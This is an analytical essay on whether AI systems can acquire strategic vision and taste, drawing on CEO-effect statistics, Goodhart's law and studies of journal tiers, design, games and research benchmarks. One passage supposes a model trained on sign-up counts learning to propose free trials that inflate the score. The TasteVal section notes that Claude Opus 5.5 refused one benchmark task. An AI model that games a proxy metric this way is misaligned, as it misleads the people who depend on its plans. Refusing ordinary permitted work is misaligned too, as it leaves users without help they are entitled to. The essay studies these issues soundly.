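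The persistence that helped with Erdős's problem should also be useful in strategy. People seldom spend weeks working out the consequences of an assumption they consider silly, but a model can do so at little expense. In 1985 it could have assumed that chip designers would start their own companies if they did not need a factory, then worked out what those companies would pay, which designs they would send first and how Intel would respond. This is much of what Felin and Holweg mean by a causal theory. The theory would also have suggested inexpensive experiments, such as asking designers whether they would sign a contract. But a designer's promise is weak evidence about a company that does not exist yet. The only full test was to build the foundry, and Chang then waited about four years for the customers his theory predicted.

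## How little feedback strategy gives, to people and to machines

A weather forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70 percent chance of rain soon finds out whether it rained, and she makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. If it rains on only half of her 70 percent days, she can lower her estimates. Learning from experience requires some signal like this, which shows whether one attempt went better than another. The same is true of training an AI model by adjusting its parameters.

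Strategy gives much weaker feedback. Morris Chang waited about four years for customers, and then he had the result of only one decision. Luck affected that result, since he did not control how many engineers started chip-design firms in the 1990s. He also could not find out what would have happened if he had built an ordinary chip company. Directors who launch a safe product and earn 10 million dollars never learn whether the bold one would have earned 100 million.

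### How many decisions it takes to detect skill

Suppose an executive picks the better of two options 55 percent of the time, and an observer wants to tell her from someone who tosses a coin. A common statistical standard allows a 5 percent risk of mistaking the coin-tosser for a skilled chooser and a 20 percent risk of overlooking real skill. If *p* is the executive's chance of being right, the number of decisions the observer needs is roughly

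n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two risks. For p = 0.55, the test needs about 620 decisions, with a pass mark of 331 correct. A coin-tosser reaches that mark about 5 percent of the time and the executive about 80 percent. For p = 0.6, about 150 decisions are enough.

A chief executive makes only a few such choices in a career. Even at two a year, 620 would take 310 years. With ten decisions, the pass mark is nine, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time will still miss it more often than not. Judging a real record is harder still, because the calculation assumes that each decision turns out clearly right or wrong and that the decisions are independent. If a firm buys five companies during one boom, all five may do well for the same reason.

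A large advantage takes fewer picks to detect. If the market gives each patent a 10 percent chance of success, and an investor's picks succeed 30 percent of the time, 25 picks are enough to meet the same standard. A venture fund can make that many investments, but no company can change its direction that often.

### When experience produces good intuition

Experienced executives often say they trust their gut. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started with opposite views of intuition. Klein admired the skill of the fire commanders he had studied, who usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out and act if they see no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

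In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed on when intuition deserves trust. The situation must have reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Experts who made long-term political forecasts, however, did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

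Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In one account, an early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a chief executive thinks a division has no future and cuts its budget, the cut may cause a decline that seems to prove the judgment right.

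Interviewers in McKinsey's *Strategic decisions* asked Klein and Kahneman whether entering markets, buying companies and investing in research offer reliable cues. Klein said that none of them really does, but that they have enough structure for executives to treat intuition as useful information and then test it. Kahneman was warier, especially of intuitions about nearly unique problems. Both warned against judging an intuition by how confident someone feels about it, because a simple, coherent story produces confidence whether or not it is true.

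Their conditions apply to intuition, which they regard as recognising a familiar pattern. Chang instead reasoned his way to the foundry from Taiwan's weaknesses and what he had seen of chip designers. Explicit reasoning can work in a situation nobody has met before, and other people can examine its steps. But a person also needs results to learn whether their reasoning about markets is any good, and those results come no faster than they do for intuition.

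### How much chief executives matter

Researchers have looked for executives' skill in data covering far more than one career. They collect many companies' yearly return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns). After accounting for differences between years, industries and companies, they measure how much of the total variation coincides with who was in charge. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15 percent.

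In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza ran such an analysis after replacing each company's profits with random numbers, while keeping the chief executives' dates in office. The method still attributed 13.3 percent of the variation to the chief executives, compared with 17.7 percent for the real profits. This happens because most chief executives serve only a few years. If a thousand people each roll a die five times, some will average above five and others below two, although the dice are identical. Fitza concluded that only about 4 to 5 percent of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

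In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) argued that Fitza had misread his results. They rebuilt his sample, with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies, and corrected for the fact that adding thousands of variables always seems to explain something. CEOs then accounted for 13 percent of the variation in company performance in the real data and none in the random data. A second method, designed for data in which executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave about 22 percent and 0.1 percent.

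Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect almost disappears whichever method is used. Good luck can last for years, as when demand for a product stays high, and the CEO gets the credit. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, allowed for this persistence and argued that the very large recent estimates and the claim that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance are both spurious.

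A stricter test is whether knowing who runs a company helps predict results that the analysis has not seen. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, ran this test on 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years and found that adding information about the chief executive did not substantially improve accuracy. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports, however, that written material about executives' backgrounds and their companies' situations explains a further 3.54 percentage points of the variation. The match between a person and a company may therefore matter in ways that a table of standard facts leaves out.

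None of these figures measures vision. Timothy Quigley points out in the University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?* that a chief executive with a large effect may be a bad one. Return on assets would have counted against Chang in 1987 and 1990, when TSMC lost money. Some executives may well have excellent foresight, but a board has little hope of recognising them from one company's accounts if specialists with 20,000 yearly results cannot agree whether the effect is nearer 4 or 22 percent.

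### Stories about visionaries

*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, shows that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose ten of every 200 new products become hits. A careful forecaster predicts two hits and gets one right. A reckless forecaster picks 80 products at random and gets four right and 76 wrong. Anyone who counts only the correct predictions will prefer the reckless forecaster. Boards and journalists often run a similar risk when they judge vision by a single spectacular success.

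Denrell and Fang found this pattern in three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had won big by going against the tide were the worst forecasters over the long term. Large gains can make up for frequent mistakes, but the reckless forecaster still loses money. If each product costs 10 and each hit returns 100, the reckless forecaster's 80 picks cost 800 and bring in 400, while the careful forecaster spends 20 and receives 100.

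Stories about founders have the same flaw, since they leave out the failures. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders were either all college dropouts or all graduates, then asked them to bet on a new company. The participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still strongly influenced their bets. Kahneman thinks companies make a similar mistake when they choose leaders. In the McKinsey interview, he says they tend to choose lucky risk-takers, who then see their luck as proof of good instincts.

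It is therefore unclear what "human-level" strategic vision would mean. Chess players have ratings and dentists have error rates, but nobody has a comparable figure for vision. Researchers have not established how much foresight an ordinary chief executive has. Using Chang or Sam Walton as the standard means choosing someone whose results are already known, and nobody can select a machine that way in advance. Karim Lakhani reasonably demands that AI be compared with real executives, but someone would first have to score the executives. Until then, Teppo Felin cannot point to a measured human ability that machines lack, and Felipe Csaszar cannot show that machines have matched it.

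### Making strategy verifiable

Csaszar wants strategy scholars to build the missing measures. In his essay for the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, he compares them to the rule for winning at chess, which gives a learning program something to improve on. He proposes three kinds:

- Performance benchmarks would test predictions about cases the system has not seen, such as how share prices react to a company's announcement or how a new product sells.
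- Comparative evaluations would ask experts to rate plans by AI and by people for novelty, feasibility and expected value.
- Capability assessments would examine what a board would want to know about any chief executive, including knowledge of the business, attitude to risk and skill at reasoning about causes.

Performance benchmarks directly address the shortage of cases. An executive learns from one career, but a model can learn from thousands of companies, and 620 product launches is not a large number for a database. However, the database contains only products that companies launched, so it cannot show how the rejected ones would have sold. The choice of what to predict also matters. Share price reactions show what investors think of a plan, so a model that predicts them well has learned the consensus, whereas sales figures can show that the consensus was wrong.

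The comparative evaluations have the same weakness as share prices. Experts who dismissed the foundry in 1986 would have given Chang's plan a low mark, whoever wrote it. The capability assessments could rule out an adviser that confuses cause with coincidence. But to show that higher-scoring advisers produce better strategy, researchers would need to compare scores with long-term results, and there are too few cases to do that.

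Mari Sako doubts that most strategy gives usable feedback. She draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. In an easy-to-learn task, there is a simple connection between an action and a result that people can observe and measure reliably. In a hard-to-learn task, people usually don't know what leads to the desired result, and the answer depends heavily on context. Her exam questions belong to the easy group and her real clients' problems to the hard one. She expects AI to help strategists mainly with well-understood problems, though she allows that technology may one day turn hard-to-learn tasks into easy ones.

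The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that a reliable measure of success matters more than a simple link between an action and its outcome. The opening line of a long proof has no simple link to the proof's success, and nobody knew beforehand what would work, but the models succeeded because a program could check the result. This supports Csaszar's view that machines could learn strategy if they had a good enough measure, but it does not show that anyone can build one. Csaszar accepts that limit for now, and would use AI where results are verifiable and arrive quickly, and keep people in charge where the stakes are high and the feedback is weak.

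### Short-term measures and simulated markets

The obvious remedy for late results is to score something that arrives earlier, such as customer sign-ups or first-year profit. An imperfect score can still be useful. Suppose 1,000 plans differ in quality, and their scores depend equally on quality and random error. On average, half of the top-scoring plan's lead over the mean score will be error, but its expected quality will still be higher than that of about 99 percent of the plans.

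The danger grows when a system can influence the score as well as choose by it. The introductory essay to the special issue cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A model rewarded for sign-ups during training might learn to propose free trials that attract people who will never pay. The errors in the earlier example were random, but here training steers the model toward proposals that the score overrates, and more training makes it better at finding them. Managers with quarterly bonuses also exploit flawed measures, but a model can try far more ways of raising the number.

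Early measures are especially likely to undervalue non-consensus plans, which often look bad before they look good. An agent that had to show a profit within four years might have closed TSMC in 1990. Its designers could have allowed for early losses, but then the agent would also have kept many hopeless companies open. To distinguish TSMC from those companies, the designers would have needed an early sign that fabless firms were coming, and choosing that sign requires a theory about the market.

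Simulated markets let people and machines practise strategy as often as their budgets allow. Lakhani proposes tournaments modelled on those that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. People, people with AI, and eventually AI agents alone would tackle the same strategic challenges, and organisers would compare the results. This would supply some of the missing human scores. Organisers could also rerun the same situation to see what would have happened if a team had chosen an option it rejected, which is impossible in real markets.

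But a simulation tests strategy only as well as its rules describe the world. Go programs could learn by playing themselves because the rules of Go are completely known. Someone simulating the chip industry in 1985 would probably have included Intel, Japanese competitors and changes in demand, but left out hundreds of design firms that did not yet exist. Without those customers, a foundry would have lost money in every run, and a million runs would have made that error look like a reliable result. Jessica Hullman recommends AI simulation where strategists are confident that they know which factors matter.

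A simulation could let new kinds of firm appear by having language models play engineers who decide whether to start one. It might have revealed Chang's market if the simulated engineers resembled real ones, but it could also have produced markets that would never exist. A further problem is that competing AI systems that learn from feedback can settle into stable patterns where innovation stops, at least in a model by Neshenko and Ryall that the introductory essay describes.

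### Skill from checkable tasks

Models may not need to practise strategy if the skill they gain from mathematics and programming carries over. Some of it probably does, because working out what chip designers would pay a foundry requires keeping track of assumptions and noticing contradictions, as a proof does.

Human experts often cannot see where their expertise ends, which is a reason for caution. Kahneman and Klein call such expertise "fractionated". Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Hullman cites evidence that language models also have gaps, and can define a concept correctly but fail to apply it to examples. In one business simulation covered by the introductory essay, newer models improved overall but became worse at managing uncertainty. Overall improvement may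 therefore hide a lack of progress in the skills that matter most for strategy.

Nobody can easily check whether the skill also carries over to long-term choices. If a company follows a model's ten-year plan in 2026, it will see the result in 2036, after developers have replaced the model many times. Researchers could test the current model on decisions made in 1985, but its training data includes the outcomes, and models trained only on old texts are much weaker. Companies have a similar difficulty judging people, since a chief executive has often left by the time the result of a long-term decision is known.

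### Training without checkable answers

Developers also train models directly on tasks that have no checkable answer. One method uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A second model scores each attempt against the rubric, and those scores are used for reinforcement learning. The criteria for a business plan might be that it names the customers, compares the business with its competitors, states the main risk and supports the sales forecast with evidence. The introductory essay suggests similar measures for research on strategy, such as the range of options, the validity of analogies and the coherence of the causal argument.

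This method can usefully teach a model to write more complete and consistent plans, but not to tell which of two consistent plans matches reality. Chang's plan would have scored well on risks and competitors but badly on evidence for its sales forecast, because its customers did not exist yet. If the developers dropped the evidence criterion, they would also raise the score of every founder who had only imagined a market.

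Another method trains a model to forecast real events that happen soon after it answers, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger this year. Its forecasts are scored against what happens, so it can learn to disagree with experts when they are wrong. Training on thousands of such questions can also improve its calibration. Good short-term forecasts would help a strategist decide when to abandon a failing plan. But these questions have fixed answers and near deadlines, and somebody has to think of them first. In 1985, hardly anyone had a reason to ask how many chip companies without factories there would be in 1995.

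When results don't arrive in time, developers can instead train a model on experts' ratings of plans, or on records of past choices, such as which papers journals accepted. Such data is plentiful, and the model may learn to apply the experts' standards more consistently than the experts do. Its success depends on how good those standards are.

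## Taste as something learned from other people's choices

A model trained on experts' choices picks up some of their taste, and AI developers have begun to advertise taste as a feature. Axios' *AI's taste test* reports two views of whether models have any. Anthropic called its model Opus 4.7 "more tasteful", explaining that its work comes closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. The investor Marc Andreessen says AI lacks taste, meaning it can't yet identify the best companies to invest in. Both could be right, since a model might please practitioners and still pick bad investments.

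Having taste means being able to tell which options are worth pursuing, but people disagree about what makes an option "worth pursuing". A publisher's editor with good taste might be someone who:

- accepts the manuscripts that other respected editors would accept (agreement with experts)
- foresees which books readers will like (audience taste)
- picks books that turn out well by some later measure, such as still being in print after 30 years (taste judged by results)
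- publishes a strange book that changes what other editors look for (setting a standard)

An editor can have one of these abilities without the others. Most research on AI and taste measures agreement with experts, because researchers can collect experts' opinions in a few weeks.

### Whose verdict counts

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how one person's taste could be better than another's if beauty is a matter of feeling. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. A system trained to agree with the other drinkers would have rejected both men's verdicts.

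Most questions of taste can't be settled by independent evidence. For these, Hume relied on the joint verdict of good critics, people with sound sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. He thought that whether a critic had these qualities was a question of fact. Later philosophers have objected that it is hard to recognise fine perception without already knowing which works are good.

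Good critics can also share an opinion that does not last. Hume wrote that judging John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Bunyan now probably has many more readers than Addison. A model trained on the best critics of 1757 would have learned Hume's ranking and correctly described educated taste at the time.

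### Learning from what journals published

Academic journals provide a long record of expert choices. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether a model could learn a field's standards from that record. With the help of experts, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They then reduced articles published after June 2025 to pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it, but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task was to identify the tier of the journal that had published each article. Each tier supplied a quarter of the pitches, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

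The researchers fine-tuned small models on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches per field, each labelled with its tier. Training three models in all eight fields required about 80 dollars in fees and 72 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Every model beat its untrained version in every field. The best score in each field ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology.

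In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, and tested 11 leading general-purpose models.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
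| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The comparison with editors is a little unfair to them. Each pitch had only about three editors' votes, and the majority score leaves out the 31 of 120 pitches with tied votes. The fine-tuned model was trained on 4,479 labelled examples in exactly this format, while editors normally judge whole papers. The model was better than the editors at inferring a journal's tier from a pitch, which is only part of an editor's job.

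The general models' low scores also exaggerate their weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. But when models only had to pick the better of two pitches, where guessing would score 50 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 78.7 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0 percent before fine-tuning and 84.3 percent after it. In the four-tier test, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from about the level of guessing to 55.0 percent. General models therefore already shared much of the field's sense of which pitches are better, and a large part of their weakness was not knowing where the field separates one tier from the next. Similarly, the editors hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to, but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

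### Why examples worked better than reasoning

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They had the model write out its reasoning before naming a tier and rewarded it when the tier was right. It scored 40.3 percent, well below the 55.0 to 59.2 percent of the four directly fine-tuned models. In mathematics and programming, training of this kind has produced the largest gains.

Their explanation is that editors' judgment is mostly tacit, meaning that editors can use it without being able to state it. If nobody can put the standard into words, a model that has to reason before choosing a tier may abandon a good first impression. They cite older psychological research in which people who analysed the reasons for their preferences made worse choices. In their own experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the model's reasoning supported one tier but its final answer was another.

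The amount of information in the reward is probably part of the reason too. In direct fine-tuning, the model is given the right tier for every pitch, and training raises the probability of that answer, whatever the model would have said. In reinforcement learning, the model only learns whether the tier it tried was right. A worthless argument almost never ends in a valid proof, but with four tiers it ends at the right one about a quarter of the time, and training then makes arguments like it more common.

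The experiment covered one training method in one field, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for judging ideas. GPT-5.5 also did no better with long reasoning (31.2 percent) than without it (32.3 percent) across the eight fields, but it hadn't been trained on those fields' standards, and it may not be able to work them out by reasoning alone.

### What a journal's tier stands for

A journal's tier records that editors and reviewers accepted a finished paper. Their decision also depended on the data, the methods, where the authors submitted it, and luck. A model can predict the tier from the question and theory alone, which suggests that both matter a lot, though perhaps partly because top journals currently favor some topics and styles of argument.

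Gong and colleagues reply that if surface features gave the tier away, the untrained models would have scored above chance. But the models could have learned during training which features go with which tier. Cutting the pitches down to short statements of the idea was a better test. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3. The small model had apparently relied on the wording or framing of the full pitches, while the larger one had learned something more general.

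Most of what the management-trained GPT-4.1 learned still did not transfer to other fields. It averaged 37.9 percent when the researchers tested it on the other seven. A company could not assume that a model with excellent taste in management research would have any taste in battery research.

A high tier also doesn't mean that an idea is true or useful. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy and warn that models may inherit reviewers' known preference for incremental work over novel work. Every pitch also came from a published article, so the training data excluded work that every journal had turned down, which would include any idea that every expert rejects.

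### Matching individual experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with individual researchers instead of institutions. The comparison was in AI safety, where it is often hard to check whether a project has succeeded. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the questions that might have prompted 93 proposals written by people. They then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.

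Four of ten experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. To find clear cases, the team paired two proposals only if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both scores. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal.

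The team then checked these preferences against the scores of the two researchers who had not been in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and the rest were close to guessing.

The human figure applies only to pairs that a confident expert found easy. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred only 53 percent of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One of the study's authors replied that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

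With 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60 percent nearly half the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Fable 5's score rose with the amount of reasoning, from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 at the highest, and rose similarly when the model scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that its result was more than luck.

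Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the scores give no sign that this kind of taste comes automatically with skill at other work.

Some of the shortfall may be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did very badly on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

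Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed with each other. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. An experiment could settle these cases. In another 21 percent, they weighted or combined importance, feasibility and novelty differently. No experiment would show which of them was right, and a model that matched one would disagree with the other.

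An unrelated dataset, also called *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), covers graphic design. Ten professional designers compared posters, logos and other images from four AI image generators. Five designers judged each set, both by overall preference and by separate criteria such as typography and colour. They agreed more than chance would predict, but only about as much as people agree about sushi or films. Their agreement on typography and on whether the layout matched the brief was roughly twice as strong as on colour harmony.

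None of nine ready-made AI judges agreed with the majority of designers more than 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A small network trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1 percent, against an estimated ceiling of 74.1 for a single designer. As with the journals, a modest amount of training on a group's choices helped more than general ability. However, the only language models Zhu and colleagues tested were ones that anyone can download, not the strongest commercial models.

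### What an audience will pay for

Audience taste is easier to measure, because people can show what they like by paying for it. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants in the United States. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started each one from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds to tell an AI coding agent what to change, with the chance to play the game between rounds. The same people then said, as buyers, the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play someone else's game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. Designers earned whatever the buyer was willing to pay.

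A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed other games. It received the plain game and a request to make it more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test or revise the result. Buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for these games and 37 cents for those that people had designed.

Two later studies recruited 180 creative professionals, 51 of them from video games, and 549 new buyers. The researchers added both studies after the first had begun, according to the trial's public registration, *Production with and by AI* (Conlon, 2026). The professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The AI was also ahead at every level of the price range except the bottom, though not always by a statistically clear margin, so even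 the best human games did not stand out.

Before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers expected their own game to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professional designers expected 17 cents more. After reading the idea, both groups expected the AI's game to earn more. Telling buyers which games had a human designer made no measurable difference to the AI's lead, and buyers who weren't told could not distinguish the human-designed games from the AI's.

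Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI won partly by having more ideas. Its one message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over three rounds and the amateurs 60. People paid for an hour's work may also not try as hard as someone who develops games for a living. The researchers doubt that the result extends to markets dominated by a few stars, such as music and books. Nobody had to buy a second game from the same designer, and models often repeat themselves, so a market full of the AI's games might become dull. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the claim that only people can tell what other people will enjoy. It tested variations on familiar kinds of game, played for about a minute, and did not test whether an AI could invent a kind of game that players have to learn to like.

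Fewer studies judge taste by later results. *TastyBench* asked models which papers would gather citations fastest, and models near the frontier at the time did poorly. Its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, and citations also partly reflect other researchers' approval. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses a firmer measure, namely how efficiently a model chooses experiments for a problem someone else has set.

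### When the standard changes

Suppose that in 1985 someone had trained a model on the chip industry's investment decisions. The training data would have contained no successful company like Morris Chang's foundry. The model would probably have put his plan in the lowest tier, as most of the industry did, and this would count as excellent taste if taste means agreement with experts.

Gong and colleagues found that their models were right 94.6 percent of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. They suggest accepting or rejecting such pitches quickly and saving reviewers' time for the doubtful ones. This could work well for ordinary pitches. But the models' confidence comes from how clearly a pitch resembles work that the field has placed high or low before, so a plan that breaks the field's rules could be confidently rejected without a person ever looking at it.

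A model of present taste can still help someone who wants to depart from it. A founder could use one to find out which part of a plan experts would dislike and whether changing it would win them over. Chang's sceptics objected that the business lacked customers. A founder who knows the main objection in advance can look for evidence about it, though the model would not supply that evidence.

A defender of AI can reply that new standards may also be predictable. Tastes often change for reasons people can observe beforehand. For instance, chip factories were becoming more expensive in the 1980s, so there was reason to expect that companies without them would eventually look more attractive. A model that had studied many such changes might learn what usually comes before them.

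The journal experiment provides a little evidence about how fast taste changes. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7 percent, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 percent. The older model's advantage over guessing was about two-thirds of the newer model's, and some of the gap may be because it had fewer training examples. In this field at least, taste changes slowly enough that today's standard is a fair forecast of the standard in a few years.

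But the older model did not account for the top journals becoming harder to get into, so it rated about 50 percent too many pitches exceptional. Someone could have anticipated that change by extending the trend in submissions, but the experiment did not test whether a model can foresee that a field will start to admire a kind of work it used to dismiss. Journals would be a good place to test this, since their records go back decades. Researchers could train a model on articles up to 2005, have it predict which neglected topics would reach the top tier by 2015, and compare its predictions with those of editors, though they would have to make sure the training data included nothing after 2005.

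Evidence from music suggests a limit to how well anyone could predict what will become popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Songs popular with visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the groups, and unpopular ones rarely did well. Songs in between could be hits in one group and fail in another. Early downloads attracted more downloads, so small chance differences at the start had large effects.

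If business standards spread in the same way, knowing exactly what each investor privately likes would not be enough to predict which of several decent ideas they will all come to favour. This limit applies to human visionaries as well as to AI. Some people credited with setting a standard may have had a good enough idea and a lucky start.

Setting a standard also depends on reach. A model that gives similar advice to many companies could change what managers consider normal through repetition alone, without foreseeing anything. Axios ends with the question of whether models will make more of what people prefer, or people will come to prefer what models make. If people's preferences shift in this way, a model will agree with experts more often even though its judgment has not improved, and scores in studies like these will no longer distinguish greater agreement from better judgment.

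## Choosing research questions and experiments

In scientific research, experiments can often test a person's judgment without relying on expert approval. Scientists also have to decide what to work on, and nobody gives them a complete list of options. In AI research, an experiment may finish within hours, so investigators can give people and machines the same problem and compare many of their decisions. Nobody can do this with ten-year company plans, so research is the best-measured example of choosing a direction.

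A scientist chooses both a question and the experiments that might answer it. Someone who studies batteries might ask why they lose capacity in the cold, or how to make them without cobalt. If she picks the cold, she still has to decide which part of the battery to test first. Choosing the question is problem framing, and choosing an experiment happens within that frame. A badly chosen experiment also comes to light sooner and may waste only a few days, whereas a scientist with a badly chosen question can spend years running sound experiments and produce results nobody needs.

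### Choosing the next experiment

TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, supplies the research question and tests only the choice of experiments. Its eight tasks resemble the work of developing AI models. The tasks are secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but the paper describes an example that is not in the benchmark. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small model. The goal is for the model to predict clean text as well as possible across all nine languages, which count equally, but the collection has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter out spam, and which of these to test first.

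The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the result. Human experts worked through the same agent, so a good idea could not fail just because its author was a slow programmer. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

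The result is a "compute multiplier", which is the expert's hours divided by the model's hours to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score. The weaker attempt counts as needing all 40 hours, and the stronger one as needing only the hours it took to reach that score. If a model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert matches the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The paper averages the multipliers across tasks using a geometric mean, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average out at 1. It compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converts the result into human terms.

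The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage over the experts could be slight or more than fourfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. There were only eight, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do, and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

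The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means new models are getting to a good answer much faster. The quality of their final results, however much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration.

One objection is that raising a score isn't taste, since a scientist's taste usually means her sense of what is worth finding out before there is any score to raise. Jaffe and Sherburn's analysis gives this objection some support. They had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by how new their methods were. Most either adjusted a standard recipe or combined published techniques, some changed a technique, and none contained a newly invented component. But the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and 92 percent of them were adjusted recipes or combinations. The tasks did not seem to call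 for invention, so they can't show whether people would have been better at it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score in four of the tasks, telling the model that it existed but not how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, this could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, which often predicted the real score badly. Deciding what to measure is similar to a board deciding what would count as success, except that here a right answer existed and a good guess could find it.

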